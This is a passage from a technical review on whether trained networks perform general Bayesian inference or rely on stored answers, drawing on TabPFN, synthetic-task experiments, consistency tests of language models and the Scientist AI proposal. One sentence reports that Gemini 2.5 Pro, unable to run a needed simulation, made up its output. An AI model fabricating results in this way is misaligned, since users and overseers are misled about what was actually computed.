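| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

On a fourth task, linear regression with three weights, the transformer also came much closer to the exact prediction than an MLP of the same size.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to the operations each task needs, such as updating beliefs about a changing state or finding an earlier item by its content. Training also matters. The transformer in the table has about 650 times the error of a similarly sized one they had tuned for hidden Markov models, so they limit their conclusions about the LSTM to their own training procedure.

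The shortest Python program for the posterior map is the same for all four architectures, so its length can't explain why some of them failed. The same is true of Gu and colleagues' comparison of two regression models.

### Choosing between kinds of hypotheses

A general updater also has to infer which kind of hypothesis applies. When a simple kind and a complex kind both fit the data, Bayes' rule usually favours the simple one, even if both started equally probable. The complex kind can produce a wider range of datasets, so it gives each one less probability.

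Suppose that 200 coin tosses contain 100 heads, and that heads and tails are each followed by heads half the time. A single coin explains this well, and so does a chain in which the probability of heads depends on the previous toss, if both its probabilities are near one half. With uniform priors, the evidence is 100! 100!/201! for the coin and (50! 50!/101!)² for the chain, so the coin is 5.7 times as probable.

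Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on mixtures of simple and complex Markov chains, and of simple and complex linear regressions. When the data came from the simpler kind, the networks consistently favoured the simpler kind, even though the complex kind could fit the data perfectly. GPT-4 showed a similar preference on problems with Boolean functions. This preference for simpler explanations of the data in the context doesn't show that a network's own code is short, because a network that stored a long list of simple and complex tasks and applied Bayes' rule to it would have the same preference.

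*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) compared such choices with the exact posterior. In its first task, a bijection of 16 symbols is equally likely to be arbitrary or a rotation, which moves every symbol the same number of places around a circle. There are only 16 rotations, so k pairs that fit one of them have probability 1/16 if the rule is a rotation, and (16 − k)!/16! if it is an arbitrary bijection. Three such pairs are 210 times as likely under a rotation, so the posterior probability of a rotation is 99.5%.

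A transformer with 2.8 million parameters got within 0.12 bits of the exact uncertainty, and one with 25 million got within 0.008 bits. The smaller network made no progress for about 80,000 training steps, then improved suddenly. This result doesn't show that either network does arithmetic, because either could store a list of all 16 rotations, which takes only about 700 bits.

Dalal and colleagues ruled out the list by giving the symbols new names in every sequence, with a header that stated their order. The network had to read the order from the header and calculate the shift. It never learned to recognize rotations, and its error was 1.28 bits. A network with 316 million parameters did only slightly better, at 1.17 bits. Training a 25-million-parameter network for 500,000 steps didn't help either.

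The parts of this task were not too hard by themselves. One network learned to translate the new names back into numbers with 100% accuracy in 1,500 steps. Another had to translate a name, add the shift and translate back. After 150,000 steps it was right 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. A program that does this is a few lines long, so a short rule existed here, but gradient descent failed to find it.

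The networks failed to learn affine maps, which multiply a number by a and add b. With 17 symbols there are only 272 such maps, and listing them all takes about 13,000 bits. A network with 25 million parameters could store thousands of such lists, yet it learned neither the rule nor the list. Its error was 1.12 bits, no better than that of a network a ninth of its size. Networks did learn addition alone and multiplication alone, so Dalal and colleagues suspect that combining the two requires too deep a calculation. For affine maps, they didn't try the gradual schedule that had sped up learning on rotations, so they leave open whether another training method would succeed.

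The networks did much better with involutions, which swap the symbols in pairs, so that if A leads to B then B leads to A. With 16 symbols there are about two million involutions, and listing them would take roughly 90 million bits, nine times what a network with 2.8 million parameters could store. The error was 0.011 bits with fixed symbols and 0.009 with new names in every sequence. Recognizing an involution only requires checking whether the current input appeared earlier as an output and then retrieving its partner. Attention is well suited to this, though Dalal and colleagues didn't look for a circuit that does it.

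They also had networks choose between involutions and permutations made of loops of three, so that neither kind was a subset of the other. The average error in the probability of each kind was about 0.001. This is good evidence that the networks select models correctly, but weaker evidence that they don't rely on a stored list, because listing all 256,795 such permutations of the 12 symbols takes about 7.4 million bits, which could fit in the network.

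(Dalal and colleagues also gave the involution problems to five general-purpose language models that newer ones have since replaced. The models' predictions moved in the right direction, with errors of 0.55 to 1.07 bits, but none had trained on the task, and the measurements were rough.)

The networks in these experiments come closer to a general updater than those trained on a single kind of hypothesis, because they infer both the kind of hypothesis and the hypothesis itself. But each network had only two kinds to choose from, and both were in its training data. Two specialised formulas and a rule for weighting them would produce the same predictions.

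### TabPFN's storage per dataset

Prior-data fitted networks such as TabPFN are trained on a far wider range of problems. *TabCUQ* (2026) explains that their training programs keep generating new datasets. As with the urns, a stored answer would almost never be useful again.

The clearest figures are for the first version. *TabPFN* (2022) reports 18,000 training steps with 512 datasets each, or 9,216,000 datasets of 1,024 rows. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the network's 26 million parameters could store 94 million bits, about 10 bits per dataset. Giving each dataset a unique number would take about 23 bits per dataset, before storing any answers.

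Later versions handle much larger tables, as Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) shows. (Prior Labs is the company that develops TabPFN. Several versions use separate networks for predicting categories and numbers.)

| Version | Parameters | Bits it could store | Rows supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 million | 94 million | 1,000 |
| 2 | 7 or 11 million | 25 or 40 million | 10,000 |
| 2.5 | 11 or 10 million | 40 or 36 million | 100,000 |
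| 3 | 53 or 58 million | 191 or 209 million | 1,000,000 |
| 3.5 | 220 million | 792 million | 1,000,000 |

Version 2 of TabPFN has fewer parameters than version 1 but supports tables with ten times as many rows, so storage did not limit version 1. *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports that TabPFN was trained on about 130 million datasets but doesn't specify the version. If it means version 2, the network had 0.2 to 0.3 bits of storage per dataset. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that version 3 was trained on more than 8 trillion tokens, or roughly 40,000 tokens for each bit of storage.

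The newest version, TabPFN-3.5, came out in September 2026 and could store 792 million bits, or 99 megabytes. With 100 million training datasets, that would be about 8 bits per dataset. The number of datasets may be higher, since Google's competing TabFM trained on hundreds of millions, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

Stored answers therefore can't explain how these networks work, and the lower estimates of memory per parameter would leave even less room for them. But in 99 megabytes, a network could store 99,000 special-purpose procedures of one kilobyte each, along with some way of choosing among them or blending their results. The storage calculation can't show whether a network uses such a collection or one general updater.

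Part of the procedure is known, because Prior Labs built it into the architecture. To predict a category, TabPFN-3 compares the new row with every labelled row in the table, gives each a weight α_n according to its similarity, and averages their labels:

p = Σ α_n y_n,

where y_n has a 1 for the category of row n and 0 for all others. This is a soft form of nearest-neighbour classification. Training determines what counts as similar, and most of the network's work goes into that. The method applies to any table, but it isn't Bayes' rule. For example, if an urn has eight kinds of ball and ten draws include no green ones, the uniform prior gives green a probability of 1/18. The average gives it zero, or a tiny minimum value, because no row in the table has that label. A procedure can thus be general without being an exact Bayesian updater.

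### Larger tables and unfamiliar data

Giving a network more data from the same prior is a fair test of its procedure, since Bayes' rule applies to any amount of data. The growth from 1,000 to a million rows isn't quite such a test, because Prior Labs redesigned and retrained the network between versions. In version 3, for example, the attention layers adjust to the number of rows, which helps the network handle tables longer than those in training.

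TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall on BeyondArena, a benchmark with many kinds of difficult tables. But tuned combinations of ordinary feedforward networks still do better on its largest tables, and when the rows to be predicted come from a later period than the training rows or from a new group, such as another hospital. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of these combinations in the last two cases.

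Many of the improvements came from changing the simulated data. TabPFN-2.5 had trouble with rapidly oscillating functions. Prior Labs improved how the simulator generates oscillations, and TabPFN-3 handles them well. Prior Labs also added tasks in which the test rows differ systematically from the training rows, and the network became better at extrapolating. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a review, concludes that no single simulator is likely to cover the diversity of real tables. It also describes Real-TabPFN, which is version 2 trained further on real tables. The extra training made it more accurate with the same architecture.

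An exact Bayesian reasoner whose prior contained no rapid oscillations would also fail on the earlier problems, so those failures don't establish that the network is a patchwork of rules with gaps where training supplied no examples. Separating a bad procedure from a bad prior requires either problems whose right answer under the network's own prior is known, or a way to change the prior without changing the procedure. The exact posterior is available for wind tunnels but not for TabPFN's enormous prior.

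Some trouble with unfamiliar data may come from the scale of the numbers rather than from the prior or the procedure. Prior Labs has released two versions of TabPFN-3 for data unlike the training data. According to Prior Labs' *Add v3 OOD checkpoints + README rows*, they have the same weights as the standard networks and differ only in how they rescale the table first. One compresses extreme values. If rescaling alone helps, the network's procedure works on more tables than its results without rescaling suggest, but only after another program has brought the numbers into a familiar range.

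Changing the prior alone is difficult because the same parameters encode the prior and carry out the inference. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (Rochussen and Fortuin, 2026) makes this point about neural processes, a related kind of inference network. When a neural process has few training tasks, one can't keep the prior from overfitting without also affecting the inference.

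Rochussen and Fortuin propose a network that separates the prior from the updating rule. One group of parameters describes a prior over the weights of a second network. Another group converts each data point into approximate observations for every layer of that network, and the formula for Bayesian linear regression then combines these observations with the prior. One can fix part of the prior and still train the inference parameters. Rochussen and Fortuin built this separation into the design, and it is unknown whether ordinary training produces a similar one inside a network like TabPFN.

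## Whether natural text meets the condition

Someone who builds a simulator can count its training tasks and write down the prior. Nobody can do either for natural text, because its tasks have no labels and nobody knows the shortest code that would generate it. To find out whether text favours a rule or a list, one has to examine how often things recur in a corpus, how much of its content follows from reusable structure, and how well models trained on it update their predictions given new evidence.

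### Repetition

A table with the continuation of every context would be too big for most networks. Finzi and colleagues use scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. By these formulas, even a very large network trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) leaves about 2.7 bits of each new token unpredicted. Storing the whole text would therefore take about 2.7 trillion bits, or 740 billion parameters at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. The table would also be useless for new documents, as the partial urn table was for new sequences.

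A list of recurring items is more realistic. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the r-th most common word appears 1/r times as often as the most common one. Suppose a million subjects, such as people, places and products, follow this law exactly, and storing a subject is worthwhile once it has come up 100 times.

| Mentions in the corpus | Subjects worth storing | Their share of all mentions |
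|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 7,000 | 65% |
| 100 million | 69,000 | 81% |
| 1 billion | 695,000 | 97% |

In a corpus with 100 million mentions, 7% of the subjects account for most of the text, and the other 93% are too rare to store. A bigger corpus makes more subjects common enough to store, but real text also keeps introducing new ones, so some are always too rare. Natural text therefore meets the evidence-per-task condition for some items and not for others, as in Yan and colleagues' experiment with common and rare Markov chains.

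Chan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, analyse this choice item by item. In their model, a learner has to label an item x, and its context contains L other items with their labels. One part of the learner, g, stores a separate answer for each item, which they call in-weight learning. Another part, h, copies labels from similar items in the context, much as an induction head does. The prediction is

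α(x) g(x) + (1 − α(x)) h(context, x),

where the gate α(x) can take a different value for each item.

The error of a stored answer falls roughly in proportion to 1/N_x, where N_x is the number of times the item has appeared in training. The error of copying doesn't depend on N_x, but it can't fall below a certain level if some labels in the context are irrelevant. In one of the paper's illustrations, there are ten possible labels and eight labelled examples in the context, and the item's usual label is correct 99.9% of the time. If one of the eight examples is irrelevant, copying has a loss of at least 0.028 nats, while the loss of the stored answer approaches 0.010. By the paper's formulas, the stored answer should be better after at most a few hundred appearances. If all eight are relevant, copying can remain as good as the stored answer however many times the item appears.

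Chan and colleagues prove that common gradient-based methods learn to set the gate about as well as possible. Transformers trained on synthetic data and on handwritten characters behaved as the theory predicts. Fine-tuning Gemini Nano 1, a small language model from 2023, to memorize certain data reduced its ability to learn from context. Their account also fits earlier experiments they review, in which in-context learning emerged when the data had many rare classes and the examples within each class varied a lot. When class frequencies followed Zipf's law, networks learned both to memorize and to learn from context.

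Natural text has many items that are rare overall but predictable from context. A surname may occur ten times in one news story and nowhere else in the corpus. A network can't usefully store such a name, so it has to use the context to predict it. But it can do this by copying the name, which is much simpler than computing posteriors. The features of text that produce in-context learning are therefore only weak evidence for a general inference procedure.

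Skewed frequencies can also give a network a strong bias towards common readings. *May* expresses possibility in about 83% of its uses and permission in most of the rest, while *must* expresses obligation or necessity in about 84% and a conclusion in the rest ("that must be the postman"). *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) reports that Pythia, an open model from 2023, scored 99% and 98% on the common meanings but only 27% and 19% on the rare ones. A Bayesian reasoner would also start with odds of about five to one for the common meaning, but would choose the rare one if the sentence were more than five times as likely under it. The low scores could mean that the sentences provided weaker evidence than that, or that the model gave the evidence too little weight.

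### Facts and structure

Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity, the length of the program in the best time-limited two-part code, for several kinds of data. Their simpler method measures the area between a network's training loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls far and keeps falling for a long time, the network has absorbed a lot of information. A stricter method trains a second network on samples from the first and counts the bits needed to specify those samples. The two methods usually rank datasets similarly, though the simpler one tends to give values several times larger.

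With the stricter method and five billion tokens of each kind of data, web text had the most learnable structure, followed by chess games and then small images. Structure was a tiny fraction of the information even in text, and over 99% of the information in the images was random.

For larger datasets they use the scaling laws. With unlimited computation, the structure that networks can extract from D tokens approaches

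β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1 − β)

nats, where β and D₀ are constants fitted to each kind of data. With their constants, the formula gives these values for a trillion tokens:

| Data | Learnable structure | Growth when the data grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 11 GB | 5.2 times |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.6 GB | 4.0 times |
| Images, 32 × 32 learned codes | 1.7 GB | 2.8 times |
| Video, learned codes | 0.9 GB | 1.9 times |

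The 11 gigabytes of structure in the text are about 3% of its total information. At 3.6 bits per parameter, they would fit in a network with 25 billion parameters, so many networks have room for the structure but not for the text itself.

The estimate in the last column of the table grows in proportion to D^0.715. If one short rule explained text, the estimate would level off once a network had learned the rule. A list of unrelated facts, however, can grow at this rate. Suppose that the fact of rank r comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/r^1.4, and that a learner does nothing but store every fact it sees. After D draws, it has stored a number of facts proportional to D^(1/1.4), or D^0.714, and the share of draws that bring up a new fact falls as D^(−0.286). The corresponding exponents for text are 0.715 and −0.285.

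A hierarchy of more and more specialised rules could produce the same loss curve, so this match doesn't show that language models only store facts. Finzi and colleagues note that epiplexity measures the amount of structure regardless of its content. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that word meanings make up nearly all of what an English speaker learns about the language, which also suggests that the list is long.

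Better evidence for reusable structure comes from transfer, where learning from one kind of data helps with another. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games with the final position written either after the moves or before them. The position-first data had more epiplexity. After further training, both networks solved chess puzzles equally well, but the one trained on position-first data was much better at judging who was ahead. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) trained small networks on the output of synthetic programs and then on Wikipedia text. Programs with more epiplexity led to better predictions of the text (a rank correlation of −0.64 with perplexity, for which lower is better), whereas the final loss on the synthetic data did not predict performance on the text. However, epiplexity ranked different sources of programs better than it ranked programs found in a single search. *Epiplexity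 Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) also found that training data with more epiplexity led to better results on other tasks.

A list of facts about synthetic programs would not help with Wikipedia, so something more general must have transferred. It may be as simple as a tendency to look for earlier occurrences of a symbol.

Training may also favour shared structure regardless of how many bits it saves. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an overview of the research, explains that a solution that works for many examples receives more frequent and more consistent updates than one that works for a single example, so networks tend to learn it faster. A network that memorizes exceptions, such as the ways penguins differ from other birds, can keep a simpler rule for everything else. The overview also mentions experiments in which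 a few very common "celebrity" items helped networks learn attention patterns that they then used for rarer items.

Whether listing an item saves bits overall depends heavily on what the context reveals. If nothing in the context reveals a person's 20-bit phone number, storing it saves 20 bits at every later mention, which makes up for the length of the entry after one or two mentions. No general rule could replace that entry. By contrast, an author's views and style in a particular document may never recur, and a reader can infer them from the first few paragraphs. Text can therefore be encoded in fewer bits with a long list of facts and some way of making inferences from a document. The inferences could use one procedure or many.

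### Tests of Bayesian updating

The coin-toss formula that Samanta and colleagues used assumes a uniform prior. A better test is one that a Bayesian reasoner passes with any prior.

One such test uses the martingale property, which requires a reasoner's current probability to equal the average of its possible next probabilities, weighted by how likely it considers each one. A reasoner that expects its probability to rise or fall on average should already have changed it. For example, after seven heads in ten tosses, the rule of succession gives heads a probability of 2/3. Another head would raise this to 9/13, and a tail would lower it to 8/13. Weighted by the probabilities of a head and a tail, 2/3 and 1/3, the new values average 2/3.

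According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models of the time violated this property on simulated coin tosses and normally distributed numbers. The review *Everything Is Prediction* concludes that language models pass such tests only partly, because the order of examples in the context affects their predictions even when it should be irrelevant.

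*Martingale Score* (2025) measures the property by fitting a line that predicts the change in a model's belief from its starting belief. The slope is zero for a Bayesian. A positive slope means beliefs the model already holds strongly tend to get stronger, which the paper calls entrenchment. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same test to agents that choose experiments, and interprets a negative slope as over-reaction. A model that ignored all evidence would also have a slope of zero, so a zero slope doesn't prove that a model updates as a Bayesian would.

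*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested pretrained models from five families and found that larger and more capable ones changed their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem.

Letting a model reason in writing has a much bigger effect. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six experiments. A model received the prior and all the relevant probabilities, chose experiments, and updated its beliefs after each result. Without written reasoning, five open models from 2024 to 2026 soon departed from the exact posterior. Using their beliefs to choose experiments reduced the final success rate by at least 30% compared with an ideal Bayesian, both in these worlds and in a game of 20 Questions. With written reasoning, the three newer models were almost exact in the simple protein worlds.

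In harder worlds, where the posterior has no closed form, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) recognized that it needed a simulation, but it had no way to run one and made up the output. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and did as well as the ideal Bayesian.

These models had a general procedure, since it worked in invented worlds with new names and numbers. But they carried it out step by step in writing, which also gets around the limit on network depth. They probably learned it from the many textbooks that state Bayes' rule, and from later training in solving problems. If so, their training data contained the procedure, and its presence in the models is little evidence that compressing millions of small inference problems produces an updater inside the network.

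Filbry and colleagues also looked for sets of bets that would make a model lose money for certain. A model that gives one of two exclusive outcomes a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.5 should be willing to pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that return at most 1. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, they could construct such bets in more than half of the 30 scenarios for almost every model and type of inconsistency. Within one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single scenario for Gemma 4 31B. A model that can see its earlier answers can make new ones agree with them, so separate conversations better test whether the network's beliefs are consistent.

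### The law of total probability

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven newer models in separate conversations. In one problem, several newspapers with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. The probability that it closes must equal

P(careful) × P(closes | careful) + P(careless) × P(closes | careless),

where "careful" and "careless" describe one of the newspapers. With the exact values, this is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked each model for all five probabilities and measured the gap between the direct answer and the sum, in log-odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

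Asking the same thing in three different wordings made it possible to separate a persistent inconsistency from random variation.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent part | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
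| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The persistent part can exceed the average gap because it gives more weight to large errors and comes from fewer problems. Its estimates are rough. The value for Claude Opus 5.5 could be as high as 0.14, and Potash could establish a persistent inconsistency only for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

All seven models were almost perfectly consistent on artificial problems that stated every probability. Words such as "usually" made some problems harder, but the gaps were largest when a claim had several linked parts and the evidence was verbal, with averages from 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.80 for Haiku. Longer reasoning didn't help. The two most consistent models reasoned the least, and a model's consistency didn't change when different wordings of the same question made it reason for longer or shorter.

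A Bayesian with an odd prior would still obey the law of total probability, so these gaps are failures of procedure. They are small for the two best models, averaging about 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. The other models' gaps vary from problem to problem, with no common direction. We would expect such scattered errors from a collection of methods that work on different problems, but a single procedure that sometimes fails on hard problems could also produce them.

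### Training on a Bayesian's answers

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked inside models trained with Qiu and colleagues' "Bayesian teaching" method. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. The user's tastes are four numbers with five possible values each, so there are at most 625 hypotheses. One copy of the 2024 model Gemma 2 9B was trained on the flights the user preferred, and another on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which are sometimes wrong in the early rounds.

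The second copy agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the first copy 69%, while the original model was close to chance. This measure favours the second copy because it was trained to imitate the assistant. But its mistakes were also more sensible. When it was wrong, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the worst choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the first copy.

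Training on correct answers should in principle produce much the same result, because the Bayesian prediction has the lowest log loss. The architecture and the short program that solves the task were also the same. The difference must lie in how much the model can learn from a limited number of examples, an aspect of training that description length does not measure.

To find out whether the models represented beliefs, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear readouts to recover the assistant's probabilities from the networks' activations. From the middle layers on, this worked well for the second copy, less well for the first, and not at all for the original model. Inserting a different belief into the second copy only partly changed its recommendations, and no single layer or token accounted for the whole effect. Giving the first copy the second copy's beliefs made it more accurate, though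 not as accurate as the second.

This is evidence of an internal quantity that works somewhat like a posterior, but not of a general updater, because a network could store all 625 hypotheses in about 6,000 bits and reweight them with a method that only works for flights.

### One procedure or many

Successful prediction doesn't require a single algorithm. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* points out that a network can predict optimally over a mixture of tasks while using specialised methods for some of them, such as a form of gradient descent for linear regression. The small transformers of Gibson, Cui and Reddy combined methods in this way, with one circuit for counting pairs and another for stored chains.

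Most of the evidence that large language models use narrow methods comes from their behaviour. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes tests in which researchers changed a famous brainteaser to make its answer obvious, and models often still gave the answer to the original puzzle. Models also do better on items that appear often in their training data. But the overview also cites studies that trace models' answers back to their training data. These studies suggest that models rely more on general procedures than on memorized answers when they solve reasoning problems.

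Potash found an example of the wrong method being applied to familiar material. DeepSeek V4-Pro had to estimate what fraction of batteries would keep their capacity if all of them were charged slowly. Slow charging had been more common on one of the two production lines, so the correct answer, 0.605, requires adjusting for production line. The model answered 0.6735, exactly the unadjusted rate among the slowly charged batteries, yet in separate conversations it correctly gave every number needed for the adjustment. GLM 5.3 made the same kind of mistake on the same problem. Both models adjusted correctly on nearly all the other problems of this type, so they had the right method but didn't always use it.

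Such errors show that a model's methods are unreliable in some cases, but they don't show how many methods it has. A single general procedure could produce them if the model sometimes misread the question.

### The Scientist AI's premises

Bengio and colleagues (2026) propose training the Scientist AI on much the same text, but with most statements recorded as communication acts, such as "this author wrote that the drug works". Whether the drug works is then a hidden variable, and the predictor has to estimate its probability. They assume that such hidden facts will be central to the best explanations of the data, because one fact can account for many claims. They also assume that language is compositional enough for the predictor to handle factual questions in fields where it has seen mostly claims. They say both assumptions need empirical support.

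Counting bits shows when the first premise holds. Suppose that independent sources report on a yes-or-no question, and that each is right 85% of the time. Without a variable for the truth, each report takes one bit. Adding the variable takes one bit but reduces each report to 0.61 bits, so it saves bits overall from the third report on. If the sources are right only 55% of the time, it saves bits only from the 139th report on. The premise is therefore plausible for claims that many reliable sources discuss. It is less plausible for the many claims that come up only once or twice, and for claims that sources copy from one another, since copies aren't independent evidence.

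Compression also doesn't guarantee that the hidden variable represents the truth. If everyone shared the same mistake, a variable for "what most people believe" would explain the reports equally well. Bengio and colleagues reply that a variable with a distorted meaning would need a longer description and fail to fit the rest of the evidence, such as measurements, contradictions and claims in other languages. This is convincing when the data include measurements, but if they consist almost entirely of opinions, little would distinguish the truth from a shared belief. Bengio and colleagues say that the predictor should then be uncertain or decline to answer.

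The results on transfer and the ability of recent models to reason about invented proteins give some support to the second premise. Potash's results count against it, because most models were least consistent when they had to combine several linked claims. The study of *may* and *must* raises a related concern, although it used an old model. In many fields, factual statements would be rarer than reported claims, so a network might interpret factual statements as reported claims. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for this with pairs of questions that differ only in form, along with paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

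They also expect predictions to improve when the system averages over hidden variables instead of answering directly. In Potash's tests, averaging came closer to the truth than answering directly in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. None of these models was trained on the Scientist AI's objective, which penalizes inconsistent probabilities, so the results indicate how much improvement that objective needs to produce but not whether it can produce it.

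The description-length argument itself applies differently here. An inference network for coins receives a new dataset each time, but the Scientist AI's predictor conditions on one fixed dataset, Dₙ. It learns to approximate

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where P₀ is the prior, y is the question and x is a context of statements to assume true. The cases that the predictor must answer are therefore pairs of questions and contexts, and it never has to process a second Dₙ. It could store the conclusions that follow from the dataset, such as the probability that a drug works, without keeping any method for deriving them from the trials.

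There are still about 8 trillion ways to choose a context of five statements from a set of 1,000, so no answer table could cover them all. But if each statement added a fixed amount to the log-odds of each answer, 1,000 questions would need only a million stored numbers, or two megabytes. A large number of contexts therefore favours a more general procedure only if the statements interact, as when one casts doubt on the source of another. How often this happens in training depends on the set of questions and contexts, which Bengio and colleagues require only to be fixed, countable and limited in length.
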